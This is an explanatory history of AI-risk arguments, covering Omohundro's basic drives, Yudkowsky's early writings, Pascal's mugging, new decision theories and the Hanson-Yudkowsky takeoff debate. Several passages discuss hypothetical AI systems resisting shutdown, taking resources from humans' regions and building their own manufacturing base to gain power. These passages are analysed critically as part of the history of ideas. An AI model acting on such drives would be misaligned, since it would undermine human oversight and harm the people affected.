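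- A strict maximiser sacrifices anything that its utility function leaves out. A machine that doesn't fully understand its own values could lose some of them for good by writing such a function.
- Being exploitable in theory may cost very little in practice. People fall for extended warranties, but they don't usually hand over their money again and again in the same blatant trick.
- A group of agents might agree to stay less than fully rational for the sake of getting along.

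Armstrong concluded that Omohundro had given strong evidence that an AI could develop these drives, but that the claim that it very probably would needs further assumptions. He offered humans as partial counterexamples, since many people avoid becoming more rational and reject powerful careers. His critique also appeared in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). Commenters on the post answered that these choices may be sensible for people, who have short lives and learn slowly. One added that the theory predicts people will give up a means in exchange for something they value for its own sake.

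A better reply to Armstrong is that the drives for survival and resources don't depend on the theorem. In 2016 Omohundro reduced the argument to a sentence about a chess player that should improve its algorithms if this lets it play better chess, and he also applied it to companies, insect hives and bacteria. The robot with the switch only has to prefer more wins to fewer and understand that it can't win while it is off, which even a rather irrational robot could do. This reply still shows that the robot has a reason to resist being switched off, but no longer shows that it would sacrifice everything else for a small gain in expected wins. Armstrong was right that the frightening version of the argument depends on a machine that really maximises a fairly simple utility function.

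Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to formalize the claim about resources in 2016. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of how much it values the state of each one. Suppose the agent doesn't care about the region where humans live, but could build something there that eventually returns the energy used to build it, as solar panels do. Then it loses nothing by building, and if the extra energy allows a better plan in another region, it has a reason to build. It leaves the humans' region alone only if its utility function gives it a reason to.

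The model is a good answer to J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, who had argued that powerful machines would behave ethically because cooperation would benefit them. Agents in the model trade only while trading gains them more than taking what they want by force. The model doesn't answer Armstrong, because its agent is a perfect maximiser from the start.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, uses Omohundro's reasoning about goals against his claim about self-improvement. Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own improved successor. People worry that they can't make a superintelligence share their goals, and an AI about to build one would face the same difficulty. Omohundro partly anticipated this in 2008, when he said that a change which subtly altered a machine's goals would be very bad by its present standards.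 He expected the machine to study itself closely before changing anything, but he assumed it would find improvements it could trust.

That is plausible for faster code or extra memory, where the machine can check that its goals are untouched, but much less plausible for building a new and far more intelligent mind. The objection doesn't refute the other drives, and it depends on one of them, since an AI that didn't care about keeping its goals would have no reason to fear a successor. If self-improvement is less likely than most writers assume, Salib wants regulators to concentrate harder on the other risks of AI.

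## What appeared first on the blogs

Yudkowsky had drafted a full account of AI risk five months before Overcoming Bias opened, so the ideas in that draft did not start on the blogs. On 4 June 2006 he sent drafts of two book chapters to eight mailing-list addresses, including SL4 and the Extropians' list, in a message that Hibbard later archived. He called the AI chapter "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and, as Hibbard quotes him, wanted links to *Creating Friendly AI* redirected to it. Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*.

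### What the 2006 draft contains

Yudkowsky (2006, draft of 31 August) warned that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He wrote that, as of January 2006, he knew of no major works on AI as a global risk to cite. This was a little ungenerous, since he cited Good, Vinge and Bostrom for particular points.

The chapter starts with people's habit of imagining other minds as human. One example is the covers of old science fiction magazines, which showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, as if an insect would find a woman attractive. Yudkowsky also described a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, in which people heard stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth. When they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they treated Uncomp much like a person. The chapter also describes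 the space of possible minds, in which two AI designs might differ more than a person and a petunia do. Yudkowsky brought this idea to Overcoming Bias in 2008.

He used the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a machine will do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean it will. The fallacy misleads both optimists who expect AI to cure diseases and pessimists who expect it to attack. The murder pill from his 2008 post on morality already appears here, as an answer to people who say that any AI able to rewrite its own code will abandon its goals.

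Yudkowsky divided the ways of failing to build a Friendly AI into two loose categories. In a philosophical failure, the programmers build the wrong thing. They might program a machine to establish communism because they expect it to make people happy, and the machine would have no reason to reconsider when it learned that communism didn't make people happy. In a technical failure, the code doesn't do what the programmers think it does. His example was a story, which he admitted in a footnote might not be true, about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the researchers had photographed the tanks in cloudy weather.

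Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely. In his scenario, an AI that could predict how proteins fold might order custom proteins from laboratories, use them to build molecular machinery and have its own manufacturing base in about a week. It could harm people without hating them, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". That line became one of the best known in the debate, and it is older than both blogs. Yudkowsky concluded that the first AI to cross the threshold had to be Friendly, because nobody would get a second attempt.

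The draft covers runaway self-improvement, capable machines without human goals, the difficulty of stating what we want, and the possible end of humanity. It has less on why almost any goal leads a machine to seek survival and resources, but Yudkowsky had explained that in 2001. All five claims were already in circulation, but a blog post could still be original if it added a new argument for one of them or dealt with a different problem.

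### Wishes and fragile values

On 24 November 2007 Yudkowsky posted *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which he asks the reader to imagine being in a wheelchair outside a burning building where their mother is trapped. The reader owns an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until it gets an outcome it has been set to favour. If it resets 99% of the futures in which a fair coin lands heads but only 1% of those in which it lands tails, the coin will come up tails 99 times in 100.

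The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user identifies their mother with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, but it resets nearly every future in which someone presses the button. In the future that remains, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

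If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck instead. Each new prohibition leaves other disasters possible. A human rescuer doesn't need these prohibitions, because blowing up the building would never occur to someone who wants the mother to live. The user also cares about the mother's health, her state of mind and, to a smaller degree, the family dog. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

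Wiener had already used "The Monkey's Paw" to give this warning in 1960, and Minsky wrote in 1984 that it is dangerous to give up responsibility for understanding how our wishes will be carried out. In 2004 Yudkowsky justified the warning by arguing that human values have too many parts for a short list of principles to cover. The post adds an explanation of why people overlook the problem. Our values lead us to rule out most terrible plans before we notice them, so the person making a wish thinks it is much safer than it is.

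Because the pump has no mind, the example also separates two questions that were confused in the argument with Hibbard: what a machine knows and what it wants. Hibbard had insisted that a really intelligent machine would know what people meant. The pump knows nothing and the wish still fails, so the defect is in the wish. For the same reason, the example can't show that an intelligent machine would fail to learn human values. Yudkowsky said so in a note he added in May 2024, after people had cited the post as a prediction that superintelligences wouldn't understand us. He wrote that the post is about how much information human values contain, and so how much a designer has to get a machine to want. The 2006 draft had already distinguished knowing from wanting, so the post gets credit for a new illustration and a better explanation, but not for the claim.

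*Value is Fragile*, which Yudkowsky posted on 29 January 2009, goes further, arguing that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. In one of his examples, a civilisation that had lost its capacity for boredom but kept every other human value might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

This is a stronger claim than the one about complexity. If value really were a sum of many terms of similar size, as in Yudkowsky's 2004 illustration, a future that lacked one of them could still be worth nearly as much as before. For a single omission to ruin everything, the parts have to work more like factors in a product, where one zero makes the total zero:

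U₁ × U₂ × 0 × U₄ × … = 0

The omission could also be ruinous if a powerful machine gave up all of the missing value to gain a little more of the others. Yudkowsky's boredom example makes the first possibility plausible for some values. He claimed only that more than one kind of loss could be fatal, not that every loss would be.

*In Praise of Boredom*, posted eleven days earlier, gives a reason to doubt that value is so fragile. In it, Yudkowsky picked sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and suggested that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these. If that is right, a future could lack a great deal of human detail and still be worth something. But he called the list a fool's errand, so it would be unfair to treat it as a considered concession.

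The idea that value is fragile is more likely to have started on the blogs than the idea that value is complex. The earlier texts describe both catastrophes and machines that leave out some of our values, but they don't clearly state that losing one value can destroy the worth of the rest.

### A mugger with a very large number

Some of the blogs' more original work lay outside the five claims. On 19 October 2007, in a post called "Pascal's Mugging", Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth:

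- 3^3 is 27.
- 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^3^3^…, containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.
- 3^^^^3 repeats the step again and is far larger still.

The stranger is almost certainly lying. But someone who maximises expected value multiplies the harm by its probability, and the probability has to be almost unimaginably small to offset a harm that large.

Yudkowsky's problem came from a standard way of assigning probabilities in the theory of ideal reasoning. A hypothesis that takes n bits to write as a computer program gets a starting probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits, its probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹, but 3^^^^3 is so large that multiplying it by this probability makes no noticeable difference. Making the program slightly longer can enormously increase the number of victims it describes. A machine that reasoned this way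 might spend all its effort on absurd possibilities. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager already set a small chance against an infinite reward. The nearest mathematical predecessor is probably a 1934 paper by Karl Menger, who showed that if there is no upper limit to how much a person can value something, one can always construct a gamble with infinite expected value for them. Menger had to design the gamble, but Yudkowsky argued that for a reasoner with these probabilities, any stranger can cause the problem by telling a story and naming a big number in a few words.

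Hanson replied in the comments that if 3^^^^3 people exist, very few of them can each be able to decide the fate of all the others, so the chance that you are one of those few should be correspondingly small. This small probability cancels the large number when the stakes are other people in a position like yours. It is less clear why it should work against a mugger who threatens something else.

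Pascal's mugging, in this form and under this name, first appeared on Overcoming Bias. Bostrom published a dialogue with the same title in the philosophy journal *Analysis* in 2009. Critics have since used the name to criticize worries about AI, as if those worries also relied on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Yudkowsky's own argument didn't rely on a tiny probability, since he thought a disaster was likely.

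### Optimisation in bits

In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky had defined an optimisation process as a system that hits small targets in large search spaces, but the draft gave no way to measure how small a target was. A passenger being driven to the airport in a strange city can predict the destination without being able to predict the turns. Almost none of the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla make a car, so its designers hit a very small target.

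"Measuring Optimization Power", an Overcoming Bias post of 27 October 2008, supplied one. List every possible outcome and rank them by the system's own preferences. Let N be the number of outcomes and n the number that rank at least as high as the outcome the system achieved. Its optimisation power, in bits, is

log₂(N ÷ n)

Suppose a machine's parts can be put together in 1,048,576 ways, and 1,024 of them work at least as well as the one an engineer finds. The engineer has exerted log₂(1,048,576 ÷ 1,024) = log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimization power. Each additional bit means that half as many arrangements work at least as well as the one found.

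The measure applies to evolution, people and machines without assuming that they think in similar ways. But the score depends on what counts as a separate outcome, and for most real problems nobody can list every outcome. Because the measure uses only a ranking, an outcome slightly better than the runner-up scores the same as one that is vastly better. A lucky guess can also score as high as a skilled choice, so one result is weak evidence about the system that produced it.

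Yudkowsky had already used bits to measure influence over the future in 2004, when he calculated how much choice a Last Judge would have. The broader idea is much older. In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby measured selection in bits and suggested that intellectual power might amount to the power of appropriate selection. In 2002 William Dembski, a defender of intelligent design, used a very similar calculation to argue that evolution couldn't hit certain targets by chance. The post may be the first to apply this measure to a system's own preference ranking, but that is a modest refinement of Ashby's work, whether or not Yudkowsky knew it.

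### Newcomb's problem and two new decision theories

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In the problem, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are:

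One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory, which Allan Gibbard, William Harper, Lewis and others developed from the late 1970s, nevertheless recommends taking both boxes. The predictor has already either put the million in its box or left that box empty, your choice can't change that, and both boxes together always contain $1,000 more than that box alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. But it can also recommend avoiding a harmless act because the act is a symptom of something bad.

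Yudkowsky wanted a theory without this defect whose followers would still get the million. Another reason he wanted one was that an AI that follows causal decision theory and expects to face predictors has an incentive to rewrite itself to follow a different theory, so nobody could rely on it to keep its original way of deciding.

On 19 August 2009, Yudkowsky set out on LessWrong the ingredients of what he called timeless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of the computation it is running. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor worked out the agent's choice by running the same computation, or an accurate model of it, the output appears in both the prediction and the decision. An agent that takes only one box will therefore find it full, although nothing travels back in time. Yudkowsky represented this by adding the result of the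 computation to a causal diagram of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had developed.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a regular on the older mailing lists, had posted another theory six days earlier. He explained that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon, so he was combining ideas from the site's discussions with some of his own. His theory became known as updateless decision theory. An agent that follows it doesn't use its observations to rule out possible worlds before it chooses. It works out what would happen, across all the worlds it considered possible at the start, if its program gave a particular answer to an observation, and it gives the answer with the best overall result.

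A puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had posted on LessWrong that March shows why this matters. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and it asks for the $100. Someone who thinks only about the world they now know they are in keeps the money. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

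½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Wei Dai's agent pays. An agent of the kind Yudkowsky had described would refuse once it had seen the coin. Many people share its reaction, since the $100 is a pure loss by then, and a theory that always recommends what would have been the best policy has to explain why that should still count.

Philosophers had come close to parts of both theories. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter argued that people who reason identically should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can expect the others to reach the same answer. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can be rational to act on a disposition that benefits you, even when a particular act it requires doesn't. Gary Drescher defended taking one box in Newcomb's problem in *Good and Real* (2006). So neither the problem nor the attempt to justify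 taking one box began on the blogs.

The blogs do seem to have originated timeless and updateless decision theory. Treating a decision as the output of a computation that may run in several places makes Hofstadter's idea much more general, and choosing without first updating on what one sees is a clear departure from the standard accounts. Updateless decision theory is more clearly a product of LessWrong, because Wei Dai built it partly from conversations on the site, whereas Yudkowsky had been working on his theory before he posted it. The case that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on either theory.

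### The debate of 2008

Hanson had read the AI chapter before the blog existed. On 10 June 2006 he told Yudkowsky that it neglected one of the issues, though he called its companion chapter on bias excellent. In late 2008 the two argued on Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. The main exchange ran to about 55 posts between 12 November and mid-December, including guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller. MIRI later collected the debate in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

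Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start in self-improving tools could ever let a small group take over, Engelbart's should have had a chance. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because building useful tools takes thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.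 He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should do any better.

Hanson then listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when earlier wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when they buy from one another. Life on Earth seems to descend from a single winner, but the gains from farming and industry were more evenly spread. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more. Yudkowsky accepted the factors and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own further improvement. He thought this was much of the reason human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea.

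Hanson based his larger argument on the history of economic growth. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, roughly every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The move to farming multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and the move to industry by about 67. Another change of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause would be the copying of human brains into computers, the scenario he had set aside in 1998. He therefore also expected rapid progress, but across the whole economy, with many firms buying, selling and copying each other's advances.

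He also thought an AI's power would depend mostly on how much it knew. He cited the researcher Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko could revise its own rules of thumb. Eurisko had some striking successes and then stalled. Lenat concluded that such programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and he turned to entering common knowledge by hand in a project called Cyc. If knowledge matters most, a small isolated project has to collect an enormous amount of it or trade with everyone else.

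Yudkowsky began his case for a fast takeoff by asking what does the improving. Natural selection built human brains, which then built science and technology. Better knowledge helps people find more knowledge, but nobody has redesigned the brain, which is much as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would improve the part of the process that had so far stayed constant. He thought Engelbart's tools had helped Engelbart's team with only a small part of its work and had not made its members more intelligent.

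Yudkowsky therefore considered steady growth in the past a poor guide to the future, because it came from roughly constant brains working on problems that kept getting harder. He argued that once a mind can use its own output to improve itself, its progress should either fizzle out or explode, and that steady progress at a human pace would require a very unlikely balance.

He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, which was enough to double the reaction every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, or 14 doublings, so the reaction grew about 16,000-fold. If each generation had been slightly smaller than the last, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky also cited human evolution, in which a few million years and a brain a few times larger than that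 of a chimpanzee-like ancestor were enough for people to reach the Moon.

A takeoff can be fast without being local, so Yudkowsky needed further reasons to expect that one project would pull far ahead of everyone else. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from 11 December, he maintained that a well-designed mind would need much less data and computing than a human. He thought a small group of programmers could teach it at first, and that it could later learn from the text and other data already online and spread to more computers as soon as it got access to them. He doubted that rival projects could exchange much, because a component built for one design of mind would seldom fit another.

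Hanson thought Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had devised for this argument and hadn't tested elsewhere. Economists have tested their ideas about growth and innovation against many cases, but nobody had done that for recursion. Hanson attributed much of humanity's success to culture, which let people share discoveries, and he expected similar sharing from AI. He also worried that people who came to see a technological race as a total war with one winner would fight it that way. Near the end of their debate, he wrote a post asking what Yudkowsky's core argument was.

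Yudkowsky's weakest claim here is that feedback almost always dies out or explodes. Suppose a machine's ability, *y*, grows at a rate *yᵃ*. If *a* is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite in a finite time, and if *a* is exactly 1, it grows exponentially. But for any *a* between 0 and 1, ability keeps growing without limit, more slowly than an exponential, so gradual improvement doesn't need an unlikely balance in this model.

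Later work has made the possibilities clearer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed that both sides write down how much further ability they expect from each investment in ability, and then identify the versions that history rules out. He had not done this in 2008. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord found that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder than recent economic models suggest. It requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, as Yudkowsky had assumed in his 1998 sum of 2 + 1 + ½ + … years. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so a takeoff could be alarming by human standards and still fit neither of the two outcomes Yudkowsky offered.

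Even so, Hanson's position is weak. His growth figures face the same objection as in 1998, that humans were still doing the inventing. Three episodes of growth are also a small sample for predicting a fourth. His point about Engelbart was stronger, because it concerns whether one team can supply all the small improvements a technology needs. An AI could be a team of thousands by itself, but it would still have to do the experiments.

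Ten years after the discussion on the Extropians list, Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that change could be extremely fast by ordinary standards, and much of their disagreement was about whether one project could keep the gains to itself. That question was not entirely new, since Bostrom had been writing about singletons since 1998 and Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter discussed the first mover's advantage. But the earlier texts contain nothing like Hanson's list of what makes a lead grow or shrink, or the debate's detailed use of Engelbart, Eurisko and brain evolution as test cases. The debate is the blogs' largest original contribution to the argument about AI risk itself, and half of it came from Hanson, who thought the main danger was overstated.

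### One case, with more readers

A reader in 2005 who wanted the whole argument had to assemble it from Good's papers, Vinge's essay, Bostrom's articles, a very long book by Yudkowsky and several mailing-list archives. The 2006 chapter brought most of it together but had little room for objections. On the blogs, Yudkowsky could spend one post on evolution, another on what words mean and a third on why people expect other minds to resemble their own, and then rely on all of them in later posts. He wrote that the thesis of *Value is Fragile* relied on more of his Overcoming Bias posts than any other single statement did.

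This made the argument easier to learn but harder to check. A reader who doubted one conclusion might be sent to dozens of earlier posts, and someone who had read them all had also spent months getting used to the author's vocabulary.

The link between AI risk and advice on reasoning was older than the blogs. Yudkowsky had urged readers of the 2006 draft to read its companion on cognitive bias first, because errors of judgment matter more when evidence is scarce. AI was only a minor topic on Overcoming Bias, so people who came for help with their own thinking also came across the argument about AI risk, and many of them would never have joined a mailing list about the Singularity.

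Figures for the audience are incomplete. LessWrong's reader surveys had 1,090 responses in 2011 and 1,195 in 2012. These are minimum figures for the readership, since most visitors don't fill in a long questionnaire. The answers also show that readers didn't simply adopt the main writer's priorities. In both years, fewer than one in five respondents chose unfriendly AI as the catastrophe most likely to wipe out most of humanity, and more chose an engineered pandemic.

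Some of the growth came through fiction. Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction, in 2010. One reader, quinesie, described following a link to the story, enjoying it and then going on to LessWrong. There, quinesie posted a first comment, about AI and paperclips, in response to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

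## How later writers have assigned the credit

Some later writers put Yudkowsky at the centre of the history of AI risk, while others trace the ideas to the mathematicians of the 1940s and 1950s or to one mailing list of the 1990s. Readers who arrived at LessWrong through fan fiction could easily think that Yudkowsky had discovered AI risk. Several of the writers had a stake in the answer, because they either belonged to the group they were describing or disliked it.

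### Yudkowsky at the centre

Both critics and admirers give Yudkowsky a leading part. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), a hostile book about Silicon Valley's plans for the future, opens with his ideas. Farrell's *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), a review of Becker's book, introduces Yudkowsky as "an AI guru who Sam Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize". Ough's admiring *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) calls him one of the most influential thinkers of our time.

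*More Was Possible*, Asterisk magazine's review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, credits Yudkowsky's writings with establishing the core of MIRI's worldview. The reviewer's summary of that worldview starts with the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky made this idea central to MIRI's thinking, but readers could easily mistake him for its originator.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on the theory of learning machines, describes Yudkowsky as one of the key people, after Vinge, to popularise the dangers of AI. It credits Bostrom with making the topic credible and with doing more than Yudkowsky to get it into the mainstream media.

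Ough's account of Bostrom's institute supports that ranking. Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject, and in October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. The blogs had prepared a smaller audience, including some of the people who later did the research.

### A line from Turing and Wiener

Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* calls Wiener the first alarmist, because he warned of destruction by machines decades before Yudkowsky or the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The article comes from Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old panics about new technology, and this context makes Wiener's warning look like another false alarm.

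People inside the movement have cited similar predecessors to make the subject look more serious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both at MIRI, cited Turing, Good, von Neumann, Minsky and Vinge as well as Yudkowsky when they introduced the intelligence explosion in an academic book. The age of a warning doesn't favour either side, because people may repeat it for sixty years either out of superstition or because nobody has dealt with the problem.

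Writers dispute Turing's place in this line. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* argues that he was making fun of the fear that machines would rise against their creators. When newspapers raised it, he replied that we faced a similar humiliation from possibly being superseded "by the pig or the rat". The article also argues that Samuel Butler's call to stop all mechanical progress, the usual starting point of the long line, was a joke mocking people who opposed machines. An Oxford University Press blog post (2018) calls Turing a voice of sanity and points out that in 1951 he described the prospect of machines superseding us as "remote".

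But in the same year Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. He could consistently have thought that this would happen, but not for a long time. In the passages people usually quote, he didn't ask anyone to prevent it. Wiener and Good did want something done, so they have a better claim to have warned us.

A list of names in date order doesn't show that each writer learned from the one before. Hardly any of the later writers on superintelligence read Good's 1970 paper on why an off switch might fail.

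### One mailing list

Evans (2022), in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, places the origin on the Extropians list, which Yudkowsky, "a teenage supergenius", joined in the 1990s. This account therefore overlaps with the one that puts Yudkowsky at the centre. In *Extropia's Children Redux*, Evans (2023) traces rationalism, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and modern AI philosophy back to the list.

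Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* gives much the same account of a list of only about 100 people, and describes it as arguably "the greatest concentration of brain power since fifth-century Athens". Ough also describes Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg as fellow Extropians, and says Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom. Bostrom later hired Sandberg and Drexler at the Future of Humanity Institute.

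Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, agrees. He wrote in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that most current transhumanism grew out of the Extropians. He has an interest in this being true, but the movement's opponents give the same history. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who use "TESCREAL" as a collective name for seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism. They argue that the values behind the race to build general AI have roots in eugenics. A summary by Globaia lists Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the active Extropians of the 1990s.

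Ozy Brennan replied in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label covers beliefs that are only loosely connected. Effective altruism is a good example. According to Ough, its co-founder Toby Ord started from the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that we should save distant strangers as readily as we would a child drowning in front of us, and went looking for the most cost-effective charities in poor countries. Ord also joined Bostrom's institute, so effective altruism and transhumanism did meet, but they began separately.

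The list can't be the origin of the oldest claims either, because it began in 1991, more than thirty years after Good's lecture at IBM. Transhumanism is older than the list too. netwars' *More Everything Forever* (2025), another review of Becker's book, mentions a friend who read about living forever at about the age of eight, which would have been around 1940. The reviewer also recalls reviewing Ed Regis's book about transhumanists, *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, in 1992. Yudkowsky has said he read the book at eleven, some years before he joined the list.

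The mailing list does help explain how ideas travelled. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Minsky among its notable members, along with Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Wei Dai. If Minsky did think up the machine that destroys the world to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Yudkowsky could have got the idea from him on the list, though no dated message shows that he did.

### Muehlhauser's timeline

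In 2012, when he ran the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser wrote two histories of these ideas for LessWrong. One was a narrative, which pedrochaves later condensed for a wiki. The other was the timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which he posted on 31 March.

For the timeline he looked for new ideas up to 1993, in fiction as well as in scholarly work. He left out texts that discussed only whether AI was possible or when it would arrive. Some of the thirteen entries concern arguments that people now associate with Bostrom:

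- In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that nations would have to hand control to superhuman machines or fall under the power of nations that had already done so. This would end with a single authority over the whole Earth, which Bostrom later called a singleton.
- In 1988 Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threatened our existence but that we had little choice about building them, because only a very capable culture could survive every virus and asteroid. Bostrom gave a similar reason in 2003 for wanting superintelligence soon.

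Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had changed gradually as people passed them on over many decades, rather than coming from "a Few Great Men." His entries support the view that the ideas did not come from a few people. They are weaker evidence that people passed the ideas on, because most give a date and a quotation without showing who had read whom. Cade and Good, for example, may have had their ideas independently.

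In the comments on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Wei Dai told Muehlhauser that the timeline may not have been a good use of his time, since knowing who first had an idea does little to help people decide what to do now. Muehlhauser answered that his assistants had done most of the work. He also hoped that a more accurate history would "reduce unwarranted hero worship".

The narrative history had mixed success at that. It gave Yudkowsky a longer biography than it gave Hanson or Bostrom, and some readers thought it looked like the worship that outsiders accused them of. Another reader reported, perhaps jokingly, that the history had reduced their hero worship of him by 20% to 40%.

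A different commenter called the timeline cherry-picked because it left out everyone who doubted the danger. When Muehlhauser asked for critics from before 1993, the commenter named none and replied that nobody bothers to criticise an idea before it becomes popular. But the original objection was sound, because there had been earlier critics. Samuel attacked Wiener's warning in *Science* in 1960, and an editorial note to Good's 1962 chapter suggested that some problems might hold up even a very good AI.

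The timeline also leaves out some of the believers. It doesn't mention Wiener or John W. Campbell's story *The Machine* (1935), in which people set a thinking machine to work on building a better one, and its progress speeds up as it improves itself. Campbell described this runaway self-improvement 24 years before Good published the idea, though as an event in a story rather than as a conclusion about real machines.

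### The quarrel over the Sequences

That September Muehlhauser applied the same treatment to Yudkowsky's essays. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, listed academic work that overlapped with them. He thought that Yudkowsky's sparse citations made the essays seem both stranger and more original than they were. For AI risk, he sorted the earlier writing by whether Yudkowsky had known it:

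| Muehlhauser's judgement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky had cited it | Williamson (1947), Good (1965), Vinge (1993) |
| He had probably read it but hadn't cited it | Minsky (1984), Bostrom (1997), Moravec (1999) |
| He probably hadn't read it | Cade (1966), Good (1970), Lukasiewicz (1974) |

The last two rows are Muehlhauser's guesses, but he worked with Yudkowsky and was well placed to make them. The last row contains the best candidates for independent rediscovery.

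Yudkowsky objected strongly. A long-standing LessWrong reader had tweeted in response to the post that the Sequences were "mostly not original", and Yudkowsky called this false. He agreed that the material on evolution, quantum mechanics and cognitive bias was standard science, and said he had presented it as such. But he argued that a philosopher who reaches a vaguely similar conclusion hasn't done the same work, because most of the substance is in the reasons and the exact form of the conclusion. He warned that a future writer could be just as generous to him and credit him with everything others worked out after 2008.

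Muehlhauser replied that he had hedged nearly every comparison, and that in his experience people usually overestimated the originality of the essays. He added a note to the post saying that most of their content was probably original. He had once told Yudkowsky that if he could save only one book from the destruction of all human writing, he would save the Sequences.

One post listed sixteen earlier texts on AI risk and machine ethics. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky's main reply concentrated on philosophy and decision theory and didn't dispute the list. He had said that he'd never met anyone who overrated the originality of the essays, but another commenter came close. That commenter asked whether the philosophy in the essays was original "other than the FAI stuff and decision theory stuff", assuming that Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's own idea.

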